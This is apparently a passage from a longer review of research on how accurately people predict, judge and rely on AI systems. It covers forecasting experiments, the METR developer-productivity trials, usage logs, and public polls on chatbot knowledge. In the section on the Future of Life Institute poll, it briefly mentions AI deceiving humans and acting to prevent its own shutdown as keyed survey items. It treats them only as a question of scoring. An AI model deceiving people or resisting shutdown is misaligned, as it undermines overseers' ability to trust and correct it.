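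Mistakes on easy tasks don't always put people off an AI tool much more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors among either the easiest or the hardest diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. More errors led to lower bids, but people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. On a separate questionnaire, the people who had seen easy diagrams go wrong lowered their general expectations of AI slightly more. The tasks differed only in how complicated the diagrams were, so the pattern of errors may have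 been easy to learn.

Specialists may be better at predicting which tasks an AI system will get right. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, and the models did better on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible. The experts weren't asked to predict the models' results, so this is only indirect evidence that they could. The models' own ratings of the same questions were poor predictors of their accuracy.

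Language models can also make predictions about their own performance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from three families estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Asking people to predict the models' success on the same tasks would show whether users can predict a model's performance more accurately than the model can.

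### Judging an answer after seeing it

In ordinary use, people usually see an AI system's answer before they decide whether to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

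| Model and questions | AUC of people's forecasts | AUC of the model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the answers apart. Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", and kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. This improved both people's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

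Spotting a mistake in a model's answer differs from predicting in advance whether the model will answer correctly. The multiple-choice questions covered academic and professional subjects that most participants knew little about. Someone might know that GPT-3.5 is weak at physics but be unable to spot a mistake in a fluent explanation about colliding carts, while someone who knows physics might notice the mistake without having expected the model to make it.

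Knowledge of the subject made a similar difference in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026). The 45 participants heard French speech and read a machine translation into English. For each sentence, they could accept the translation or spend points on a professional one. A separate program then answered a question about the passage, and participants earned points if it answered correctly. This task measures whether people can find the mistakes that matter for a purpose, which is closer to real use than rating a translation's overall quality.

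Participants with intermediate or fluent French earned more as they went on, but those with only basic French did not, and came to buy more translations than they needed. People learned to notice incomplete or unnatural sentences but had trouble learning that the system was worse on some topics than others. Showing them the system's transcription of the French helped them learn. Highlighting likely errors raised their accuracy, but they relied on the highlights too much and learned less about the system. These comparisons are tentative because there were only 13 to 18 people at each level of French.

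### Some systems are easier to predict than others

A low score may be due to the system as well as the person. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts that one of the algorithms had ranked, without any explanation, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

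Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict how an algorithm ranks posts only if the idea behind the ranking is familiar to them, it holds together as a single idea, and the algorithm applies it much as they would. Predictions were most accurate when an algorithm met all three conditions and close to chance when it failed even one. An algorithm that used a large language model could be more predictable than one that only counted certain words. People therefore don't need to know how an algorithm works inside to predict it, which is another reason to measure beliefs about mechanism and capability separately. The study did not test whether people can predict if an algorithm will do a job correctly.

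The main problem in research on whether people can predict a chatbot's personality is the standard used to score their predictions. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had people write a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotional support chatbot. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, such as empathy and flattery. But Karny and colleagues scored these judgments against patterns of activity inside a small Llama model as it processed the prompt, rather than against what the chatbot then wrote, so someone who correctly expected warm replies could still be marked wrong. Showing people these internal scores increased their trust but did not change how they revised their prompts.

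### The items can decide the result

Choosing unusually hard questions makes people look overconfident in an AI system. Steyvers and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions to span the range of the models' internal confidence, although very low confidence was rare in the full set. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of the selected questions right and PaLM 2 only 50 per cent, so someone who knew how well these models usually did on such questions would probably have overestimated them here. In the translation study, Han and colleagues chose 11 passages on which the system's mistakes led to a wrong answer and only 5 on which they didn't, so a person who distrusted all machine translation had an advantage.

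Discrimination depends on the choice of items too. Almost anyone can tell that a chatbot is more likely to name the capital of France than next week's lottery numbers, so a test full of such contrasts will produce high AUCs, while a test made up only of tasks that the system gets right about half the time will produce low ones. As systems improve, they fail less often on everyday tasks, and investigators have to search harder for failures. The best solution is to sample from tasks that the people being studied bring to the system and, if the investigator adds extra failures, to give those failures less weight when calculating bias.

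Each result also applies only to the system tested. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) grouped school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. It found one such skill for GPT-4o, five for GPT-3.5 and seven for Claude 3 Sonnet. A teacher who had learned GPT-3.5's five weaknesses would be wrong about most of them after switching to GPT-4o. Most of the forecasts in this section concern models from 2022 to 2024, and even the 2026 translation study used Whisper, a speech model from 2022. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well people can predict the systems they use now.

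### Asking for probabilities, choices or bids

Many people find probabilities awkward, and some use "50 per cent" to mean "I don't know". Researchers have tried other formats, but each gives less information than asking for a probability on each task.

| What people give | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each task | Steyvers and colleagues | Bias, calibration and discrimination |
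| A number of successes out of 12 | *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) | Bias, and discrimination between sets of tasks but not within them |
| A choice between two items | Popowski and colleagues | Discrimination only |
| "Would use", "would not use" or "uncertain" | Stringham and colleagues | Rough discrimination |
| A bid for the chance to win a reward | Anthis and colleagues | Belief mixed with attitudes to risk |

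Bids are especially hard to interpret. Someone who cared only about their average winnings would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. The average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents would then correspond to chances of 54, 48 and 42 per cent, but these people had just watched the tool succeed on 90, 70 and 50 per cent of its attempts. They may have bid less because they disliked risk, or because they had to write the tool's prompt themselves and doubted they could do it well.

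People can also misunderstand simple instructions. When Stringham and colleagues tried their task on six online workers, some wrote nonsense, and others assumed they could look things up elsewhere. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, only two of six responses suggested that the person understood the task, so they recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends instead. If a prediction task is too confusing for online workers, a national sample will have trouble with it too, and the scores will partly measure how well people follow instructions.

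### Learning during the test

People's beliefs can change while researchers are measuring them. Kelly and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many another person or an AI system had got right in each set. Without feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Those who saw the true scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, so their average over the whole session would not describe their beliefs at either the start or the end. Anthis and colleagues partly avoided this problem by hiding the results of people's own prompts until the end.

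Experience doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. Dreyfuss and Raux had people make 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and told them after each decision whether it had succeeded. The best strategy was to give humans the problems that people find easy and give the AI the rest. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, only 55 per cent of participants ended up with this strategy, compared with 73 per cent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Many of the others gave every problem to the AI.

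Teaching people about a model's weaknesses may help more. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then asked about the same questions again; 18 of the 20 people improved. An earlier study found no benefit from similar teaching, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can recognise that a model will fail and still be unable to answer the question themselves, so asking whether they would use the model is a better test of what they learned about it.

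The study describes no group that went without the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. People also got much worse on some subjects, such as moral scenarios, where their accuracy fell from 64 to 12 per cent, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them.

### Can a prediction task rank individuals?

These studies were designed mainly to compare groups, systems or ways of presenting AI, and a task that does this well may still be too imprecise to rank individuals. Steyvers and colleagues gave each participant 40 questions. If the model gets half of them right, the margin of error for a person who scores an AUC of 0.60 is about ±0.18 by a standard approximation, so their true AUC could be anywhere from below chance to nearly 0.80. With 200 questions, the margin would still be about ±0.08.

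Making 200 forecasts would take most people more than an hour, and tired people may answer carelessly. It is also unclear how much a person's score would change if they took the forecasting test again a week later with new items. An investigator could find out by giving the same people two sets of items of similar difficulty, without feedback and without changing the AI system. Until someone has done this for a particular test, a school could reasonably use the test to compare 200 teachers as a group before and after a course, but not to decide whether one person may use the chatbot unsupervised.

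## Does the way people use AI show what they believe it can do?

Prediction tasks are slow, and people's beliefs can change during the task. Researchers can avoid both problems by watching people use AI in their ordinary work. If a lawyer pastes a chatbot's summary of a contract straight into a letter, she presumably thinks the summary is right. But whether people hand over a task, check an answer or override it also depends on the effort involved, how serious a mistake would be, their habits and what their employer allows.

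### The same belief can lead to different conduct

Suppose Amina and Jonas both believe that a chatbot's contract summaries are right nine times in ten, and both need five minutes to check one. Amina uses the summaries to decide which contracts to read first, so a wrong one wastes about ten minutes of her time. Jonas sends them to clients, and fixing the problems caused by a wrong one would take him about ten hours. Amina loses an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute per summary by not checking, so she doesn't check. Jonas would lose 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes, so he always checks. Someone who only counted checks would conclude that Amina trusts the chatbot and Jonas doesn't.

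If a check always catches a mistake, it is worth making when

(1 − p) × L > c,

where p is the believed chance that the output is right, L is the cost of a mistake that gets through, and c is the cost of checking. This is the same as p < 1 − c/L. Jonas's checking therefore shows only that he thinks the summaries are right less than 99.2 per cent of the time, and Amina's not checking shows only that she thinks they are right more than half the time.

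An investigator could narrow these ranges by watching the same person at several levels of risk. But investigators rarely know the costs this precisely. And if Jonas's firm requires him to check every summary, they can't infer what he believes from his checking.

### Using AI for things people can easily do themselves

People often use AI when they hardly need it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, with a GPT-4o chatbot just below the answer box. Participants used the chatbot on 47 per cent of the tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for 33 per cent. On five of the tasks, about 2 per cent of the second group chose AI, while 21 to 54 per cent of the first group used it.

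Few of these people can have thought they needed help to add 27 and 56. Yu and colleagues counted a single prompt as use, and acknowledge that some participants were just curious or wanted to check their own answer. They interpret the gap between 33 and 47 per cent as a sign that people underestimate how much they use AI. However, the question was about preference, and someone who prefers to work alone can still use a chatbot that is right in front of them.

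In a second experiment, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do them with or without GPT-4o.

| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier tasks people were 10 seconds slower with AI. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and dealing with the reply took another 38.

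People correctly judged whether GPT-4o could do the tasks. The researchers discarded 2.3 per cent of the AI-assisted answers as incorrect or poor, compared with 4.7 per cent of the unassisted ones. But people misjudged how long it would take them to ask for help and read the reply, and a stronger model would do little to shorten that time. A person may therefore be right that a system can do a task and still overestimate how useful it will be.

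Habit can also affect whether people use AI. In a third experiment, with 592 people, those who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5 per cent of the easy tasks that followed, while those who had done the first two alone chose it for 27.7 per cent. The AI group was slightly less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, so their beliefs may have changed a little, but they may just have carried on as they had started.

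### Software developers who thought AI was speeding them up

The best-known comparison of belief and outcome comes from a trial that METR, which also produced the time-horizon measurements, ran between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

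| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about whether AI would make them faster or slower, and many hours of using it barely changed their minds.

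This belief would have been hard to infer from what the developers did. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code, which looks like distrust. But in the recorded sessions they used AI on about 84 per cent of the tasks where they were allowed to. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, which is a good reason to use it even if it is slower. METR also paid them $150 an hour, so working slowly did not cost them money.

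The first trial's result is out of date as a guide to AI's effect on developers. In an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten returning developers and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect (38 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones). But the true speed-up is probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A developer who says today that AI saves time may well be right. The first trial is still good evidence that skilled users can misjudge the effect of a tool they use every day.

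Strong belief in AI may be only part of why developers refused paid work rather than do it without AI. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is at least partly about comfort. Some evidence suggests that the developers knew where AI helped. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 12 per cent speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall.

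### Overestimating work done with AI

People can also misjudge AI-assisted work they have just finished. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people use GPT-4o to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. They averaged 12.98 correct answers, compared with 9.45 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI, but on average they believed they had solved 16.50. The improvement and the overestimate are both about 3.5 points, although Fernandes and colleagues describe them as three and four.

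Participants also estimated how many of the problems GPT-4o would solve on its own, which directly measures what they believed it could do. Their average estimate was 16.5 before the task and 17.7 afterwards. GPT-4o averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so people's estimates became less accurate with experience. The estimates vary so much that a few people must have entered numbers above 20, but the groups without such answers still averaged about 16 before and 18 after. People may have overrated their own results largely because they overrated the system that had supplied many of the answers.

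In the Aalto University study, participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores somewhat more (r = 0.21). Technical understanding is one of three parts of SNAIL, the questionnaire they used to rate their AI literacy. The correlations for the other two parts, critical appraisal and practical application, were 0.10 and 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The study did not test what participants knew about AI. One of the researchers is quoted in the university's news release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is too strong given these results.

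The release also says that most users prompted ChatGPT only once per question, and describes this as a sign of blind trust. But in the experiment with 246 people, participants had to prompt at least once per problem, and a button copied the problem for pasting into the chat. Prompting once was the least effort the experiment allowed, so people who didn't care about the answer would have behaved the same way as people who fully trusted it.

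People don't always overestimate their performance in AI experiments. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), with 704 participants, found that people in all five groups, including the one without AI, underestimated their scores on a six-question final test by 0.5 to 0.9 points on average. They were still more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones, as Fernandes and colleagues also found.

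### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The acceptance rate, the share of outputs a person accepts, doesn't measure this. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three people each accept 80 of the 100.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Appropriate decisions |
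|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Person B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Person C | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

A makes no mistakes, B does no better than random choice, and C accepts every wrong answer while rejecting 20 right ones. Someone who accepted everything would make 80 appropriate decisions, more than B or C, without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

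Researchers should therefore report how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this in an experiment with law-school admission questions and predictions from ChatGPT-5. It compares how often people agree with correct predictions and recover from incorrect ones when they see the prediction alone, with an explanation, or with the model's stated probabilities. Each participant answered ten questions. If the AI gets eight right, each person sees only two mistakes, too few to judge how well that person catches them.

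It also helps to ask people for their own answers before showing them the AI's, because someone who agrees with a correct answer may have already worked it out without relying on the AI.

People can rely on AI appropriately without having accurate beliefs about it. As the experiments on judging answers showed, someone may reject a wrong answer because they know the subject, without having expected the system to fail. Accepting a wrong answer also isn't always a bad decision. Amina accepts about one wrong summary in ten, but she knows this and saves time overall. Judging her by each summary would penalise her for a sensible policy, so a fair measure has to consider how much effort checking takes and how much harm mistakes cause.

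### Asking people about their conduct

Observing people takes a lot of resources, so some researchers ask them about their habits and then check the answers against a task. For example, in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) gave 191 people the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale and also asked them to mark 12 statements in a chat window powered by GPT-4o as correct, incorrect or unsure. Six statements were true and six false, so someone who marked them all correct, or all incorrect, would score 50 per cent. Half of each set came with a working link to relevant evidence, while the rest had a broken link, an irrelevant one or none.

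The scale explained only 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. It predicted accuracy best on statements without a useful link (8 per cent), and its relationship with accuracy on the other statements could have been due to chance. Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, which is plausible, but the researchers relied on people's own reports of how much they had checked. "Unsure" also counted as wrong, so high scorers may have been more accurate because they knew more or because they were more willing to commit to an answer. Because the researchers chose how many statements were false, the task can't show whether people know how often GPT-4o makes mistakes.

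People may claim good habits on such a scale to look responsible. In an earlier sample of 290 people, however, Lau and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scale's scores and a measure of that tendency (r = 0.01).

Other self-reports have been less predictive. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills and thinking habits did not predict how they managed a language model in a science task or how well they did on it. After a workshop, their behavior changed more clearly than their self-ratings did.

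A questionnaire can also ask about a task people have just completed, so they have less to remember. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, developed one for students who had used AI to solve a problem. It distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Collaborative use involves relying on AI through other students. According to Verí, the researchers found these patterns in 800 responses, then checked them in 730 more and in 1,173 from a second activity. The overall alpha was 0.84.

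Hou and colleagues stress that the same students may rely on AI differently in technical tasks such as coding. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) found a similar distinction between managing one's use of AI and evaluating its output. But it also found a pattern missing from Hou's scale, in which students hand over small jobs such as polishing and rephrasing, and nothing equivalent to collaborative use. A student's reliance score therefore describes how they used AI for one kind of work, not a fixed trait or a general belief about AI.

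In another experiment, Hou and colleagues collected students' chat histories, group reports and questionnaires. Training in critical thinking reduced thoughtless use of AI and the adoption of AI-generated content, but did not significantly change how students rated their own critical thinking. The researchers would have missed the improvement if they had used only questionnaires about critical thinking.

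### Scenarios from a real job

Employers can also present people with decisions from their own work. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, in the US Navy robotics programme mentioned earlier. They began with Hornberger's test, but some of its questions were out of date, including one based on the idea that AI cannot understand irony, so they replaced more than half of them. Trainees improved on each unit's quizzes, but their scores on the new test still did not rise significantly after the course.

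Bogart and colleagues then wrote multiple-choice questions about naval situations. In one, a model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague descriptions such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that inconsistent labels may stop the model from learning useful patterns. Trainees also did three practical or written tasks, and the researchers compared how well the revised test and the scenario questions predicted trainees' results on those tasks.

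| Task | Correlation with revised test | Correlation with scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their decisions in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Collecting and organising images for training | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Training a model to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |

These figures come from only ten people. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.13 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.70 and −0.46 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.24, so the study can't establish that the scenarios are better. According to the text, the revised test was the better predictor for the written explanations, but the table shows this for the image collection.

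The idea is promising because the questions involve decisions similar to those a worker might face, though AI specialists wrote them without help from naval experts. But a trainee who chooses "check the labels" on the test may still skip the check on a busy day. Similarly, people in the experiment by Yu and colleagues used AI more often than others said they would prefer to.

### What usage logs could add

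Usage logs can show which tasks people hand over to AI systems, whether they rephrase a request or correct a reply, how much of an AI's code they keep, and whether they become more careful after a mistake. Logs can also cover thousands of sessions without interrupting anyone. For example, Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of the organisation's technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code to look for an upper limit on how much such agents raise productivity.

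But logs miss some of the most important evidence about beliefs. Ruth, the statistics teacher, underestimates her chatbot's ability to handle proofs, so she never gives it any, and her log contains no trace of this belief. If she went to a library to check the page numbers it gave her, her log would look the same as if she had copied them without checking. Logs also rarely record whether an answer was right or how much harm a mistake would have done, so researchers cannot tell from logs alone whether reliance was appropriate.

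Researchers could fill some of these gaps by having the software display the question "How likely is this to be right?" with a small random sample of replies, before the user acts on them. An investigator could check the same replies later. Researchers would then know what the user believed about each reply, what the user did with it and whether it was right. To find tasks like Ruth's proofs, they would have to ask people what they had done without AI that week and why.

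Studying people's chats can seriously invade their privacy. The chats may include their illnesses, debts, legal problems and employers' secrets, as well as details about friends and patients who never agreed to take part. Removing names often isn't enough, because a job, a town and an unusual illness may together identify someone. Screen recordings like those in METR's 2025 trial reveal even more. People who know that their employer is reading their chats may also stop asking basic questions or move to a private account, which would make the log a misleading record of what they do.

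Researchers can reduce the risk by asking for consent, letting people delete conversations before sharing them, and having the software send only counts, such as how many replies a person edited. But counts alone, like the acceptance rate, don't show whether the replies were right. One compromise is to collect counts from everyone and full text from a small group of paid volunteers, although people who agree to share their chats may use AI differently from those who refuse.

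## What do surveys reveal about the public's and officials' understanding of AI?

Unlike usage logs, surveys can cover people who never use chatbots, as well as officials, few of whom would share their logs. Pollsters mostly ask how much people have heard about AI, test their factual knowledge of it, ask how often it makes mistakes, or describe a situation and ask what could go wrong. These questions can give very different impressions of the same public, and few of them show whether people's beliefs about what AI can do are accurate.

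### Having heard a lot about AI

In 2022, 26 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, that they had heard or read a lot about AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 48 per cent by February 2026. Nearly all of the rise had happened by 2025, so a small change in the question's wording in 2026 can't explain it. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 per cent in August 2024 to 44 per cent in February 2026.

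These figures show how much attention AI gets, but not how well people understand it, since someone who has read ten exaggerated articles has heard as much about AI as someone who has read ten careful ones. Pew's question about confidence doesn't measure understanding either. In the 2026 survey, 18 per cent of adults, or more than a third of chatbot users, were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. But the comparisons of self-ratings with test scores showed that this kind of confidence is a poor guide to knowledge.

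Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, 8 per cent robots or science fiction, 7 per cent images and videos, and 3 per cent search engines. Because people have different technologies in mind, pollsters should ask about a named product rather than "AI".

### What a chatbot does when it answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and published the full data. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the factual questions. Of those polled, 86 per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39 per cent knew that chatbots learn to write from huge amounts of existing text.

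| Answer | Share of adults | How well it describes a chatbot that can search the web |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | It may find relevant pages first, but it usually writes its own answer from them |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns (counted as correct) | 28% | Describes how the model writes, but leaves out the search |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Wrong, though some simpler customer-service bots do work this way |
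| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% | Wrong |

If everyone had chosen at random, each answer would have received about 25 per cent. The 28 per cent for next-word guessing is within the poll's ±3.2-point margin of error of that figure, so the poll is little evidence that the public knows the textbook answer. The 45 per cent for the database is far above what random choice would produce.

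Regular users did no better than other people, with 27 per cent choosing next-word guessing and 44 per cent choosing the database. If "regular users" are the 30 per cent who use chatbots at least sometimes, the margin of error for comparing them with everyone else is about ±6 points. Regular users might therefore have an advantage of up to about five points, but not a large one. This fits the earlier finding that daily use doesn't necessarily teach people how a chatbot works.

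Many of the 45 per cent may not have had a firm belief about databases. The four shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that respondents could not answer "not sure". When Pew Research Center asked Americans in May 2023 how large language models work, 53 per cent said they weren't sure, 32 per cent got the question right and only 15 per cent got it wrong (*What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*, 2023). The percentages from the two polls aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed and the polls took place more than two years apart. But a "not sure" option lets pollsters separate people who hold a mistaken belief from people who have never thought about the question, and the two groups need different help.

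The answer key was easier to defend when chatbots couldn't search the web. A user who has watched a chatbot search and list its sources has good reason to choose "looking up". That answer is wrong mainly because of the word "exact", since the chatbot normally composes a new reply and can misreport what it found. The answer marked correct also includes "guessing", which may put off people who have found their chatbot reliable. The poll is therefore good evidence that few Americans would choose the textbook description of a language model, but weak evidence that they misunderstand the products they use.

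A fairer poll could ask whether a named chatbot can search the web before answering, and whether it can still give a false answer after finding a page with the correct information. Respondents could get both questions right without knowing anything about next-word prediction, and an investigator could verify the correct answer to each.

Letting people explain in their own words would avoid misleading answer options, but their answers can be hard to interpret. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India, found that people lacked clear words for how chatbots work and fell back on human ones such as "thinking" and "reading". Someone who says that a chatbot "reads" a website may believe it reads as a person does, or may just lack a more accurate word.

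### Scoring the public on what AI can do

One poll scored people's beliefs about what AI can do. In autumn 2025 the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For each of 16 abilities, respondents said whether AI already had it, would have it within a certain number of years or would never have it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 24 per cent of adults as high in knowledge (12 to 16 correct), 61 per cent as moderate (8 to 11) and 15 per cent as low (7 or fewer).

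A "moderate" score is less impressive than it sounds. If the scoring distinguishes only between "already can" and every other answer, someone who tossed a coin for each item would land in the moderate group 56 per cent of the time, the low group 40 per cent and the high group 4 per cent. The public clearly did better than coin-tossing, but some of the items were easy, such as whether AI can recommend films.

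Several items have doubtful answer keys. Bryson Gillette counts "experience genuine emotions" as something AI cannot do, but this is a philosophical position that can't be checked by running a system. It also counts running a successful company as beyond AI, though the published summary doesn't specify the size of the company, the amount of human help or the standard of success. Just under half of adults gave the keyed answer that AI can deceive humans, and fewer gave the keyed answer that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. For both, the right answer may depend on whether "can" means that a system has done it in an experiment or that it does so in ordinary use.

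The last two items also complicate the poll's main political finding that people who know more about AI's capabilities worry more about advanced AI. For example, 79 per cent of high scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. But someone who already fears AI is more likely to say that it can deceive people and resist shutdown, and gains two marks for doing so. These two items may therefore account for part of the relationship. An analyst with the full data could check by rescoring the test without them.

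Bryson Gillette describes AI use in all of the poll's three groups as similar to the national average, although low scorers were somewhat more likely never to have tried it. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert tended to share the low scorers' opinions, including relatively high support for unrestricted development (46 and 39 per cent). The published summary doesn't give the self-described experts' scores, so it is unclear whether they also scored low.

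### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

Another question in the Searchlight poll was about the meaning of "hallucination", the usual term for false information that an AI system makes up. The right meaning was chosen by 51 per cent, while 21 per cent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18 per cent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but people can know that without knowing the word "hallucination".

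For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18 per cent said "rarely" and only 2 per cent said "never". A majority also said that it makes up things that don't exist at least sometimes. The researchers named that mistake for their respondents, and people tend to agree with suggestions on a list, so true awareness may lie between the results of the two polls. Still, it seems very unlikely that half the public believes chatbots never invent anything.

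It is much harder to say whether people know how often AI is wrong. A chatbot that is "sometimes" wrong could make a mistake in one answer out of fifty or one out of three. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked what percentage of answers contained errors and which subjects were more reliable. A pollster could ask, "Out of 100 questions about local housing law, how many would this chatbot answer correctly?" and compare people's estimates with the chatbot's score on a real test.

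Even a question about a specific kind of mistake can lack a right answer if it is unclear which product the question covers. In the same survey, 54 per cent said that generative AI makes typos and grammatical errors often or sometimes, and 30 per cent said it never does. The definition that respondents had read covered chatbots, images and videos, so two people could give opposite answers and both be right if one was thinking of the garbled lettering in AI-made pictures and the other of a chatbot's neat paragraphs.

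People's answers about how often AI makes mistakes also vary with their feelings about it. After adjusting for other answers, Kelley and colleagues found that people who were very or extremely concerned about generative AI had 4.55 times the odds of saying it makes mistakes often or very often, compared with people who weren't concerned. People who found it very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of those who found it useless. Whether people used it made no detectable difference. Seeing mistakes may worry people, or worried people may assume there are more mistakes, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

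The five researchers, three of whom work for Google, conclude that regular users are already aware of mistakes and don't need constant reminders. Google sells generative AI products and benefits from this conclusion, so an independent repeat of the survey would be valuable. But the result is plausible. In an August 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that about half of the people who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. Pew didn't check whether those stories were wrong.

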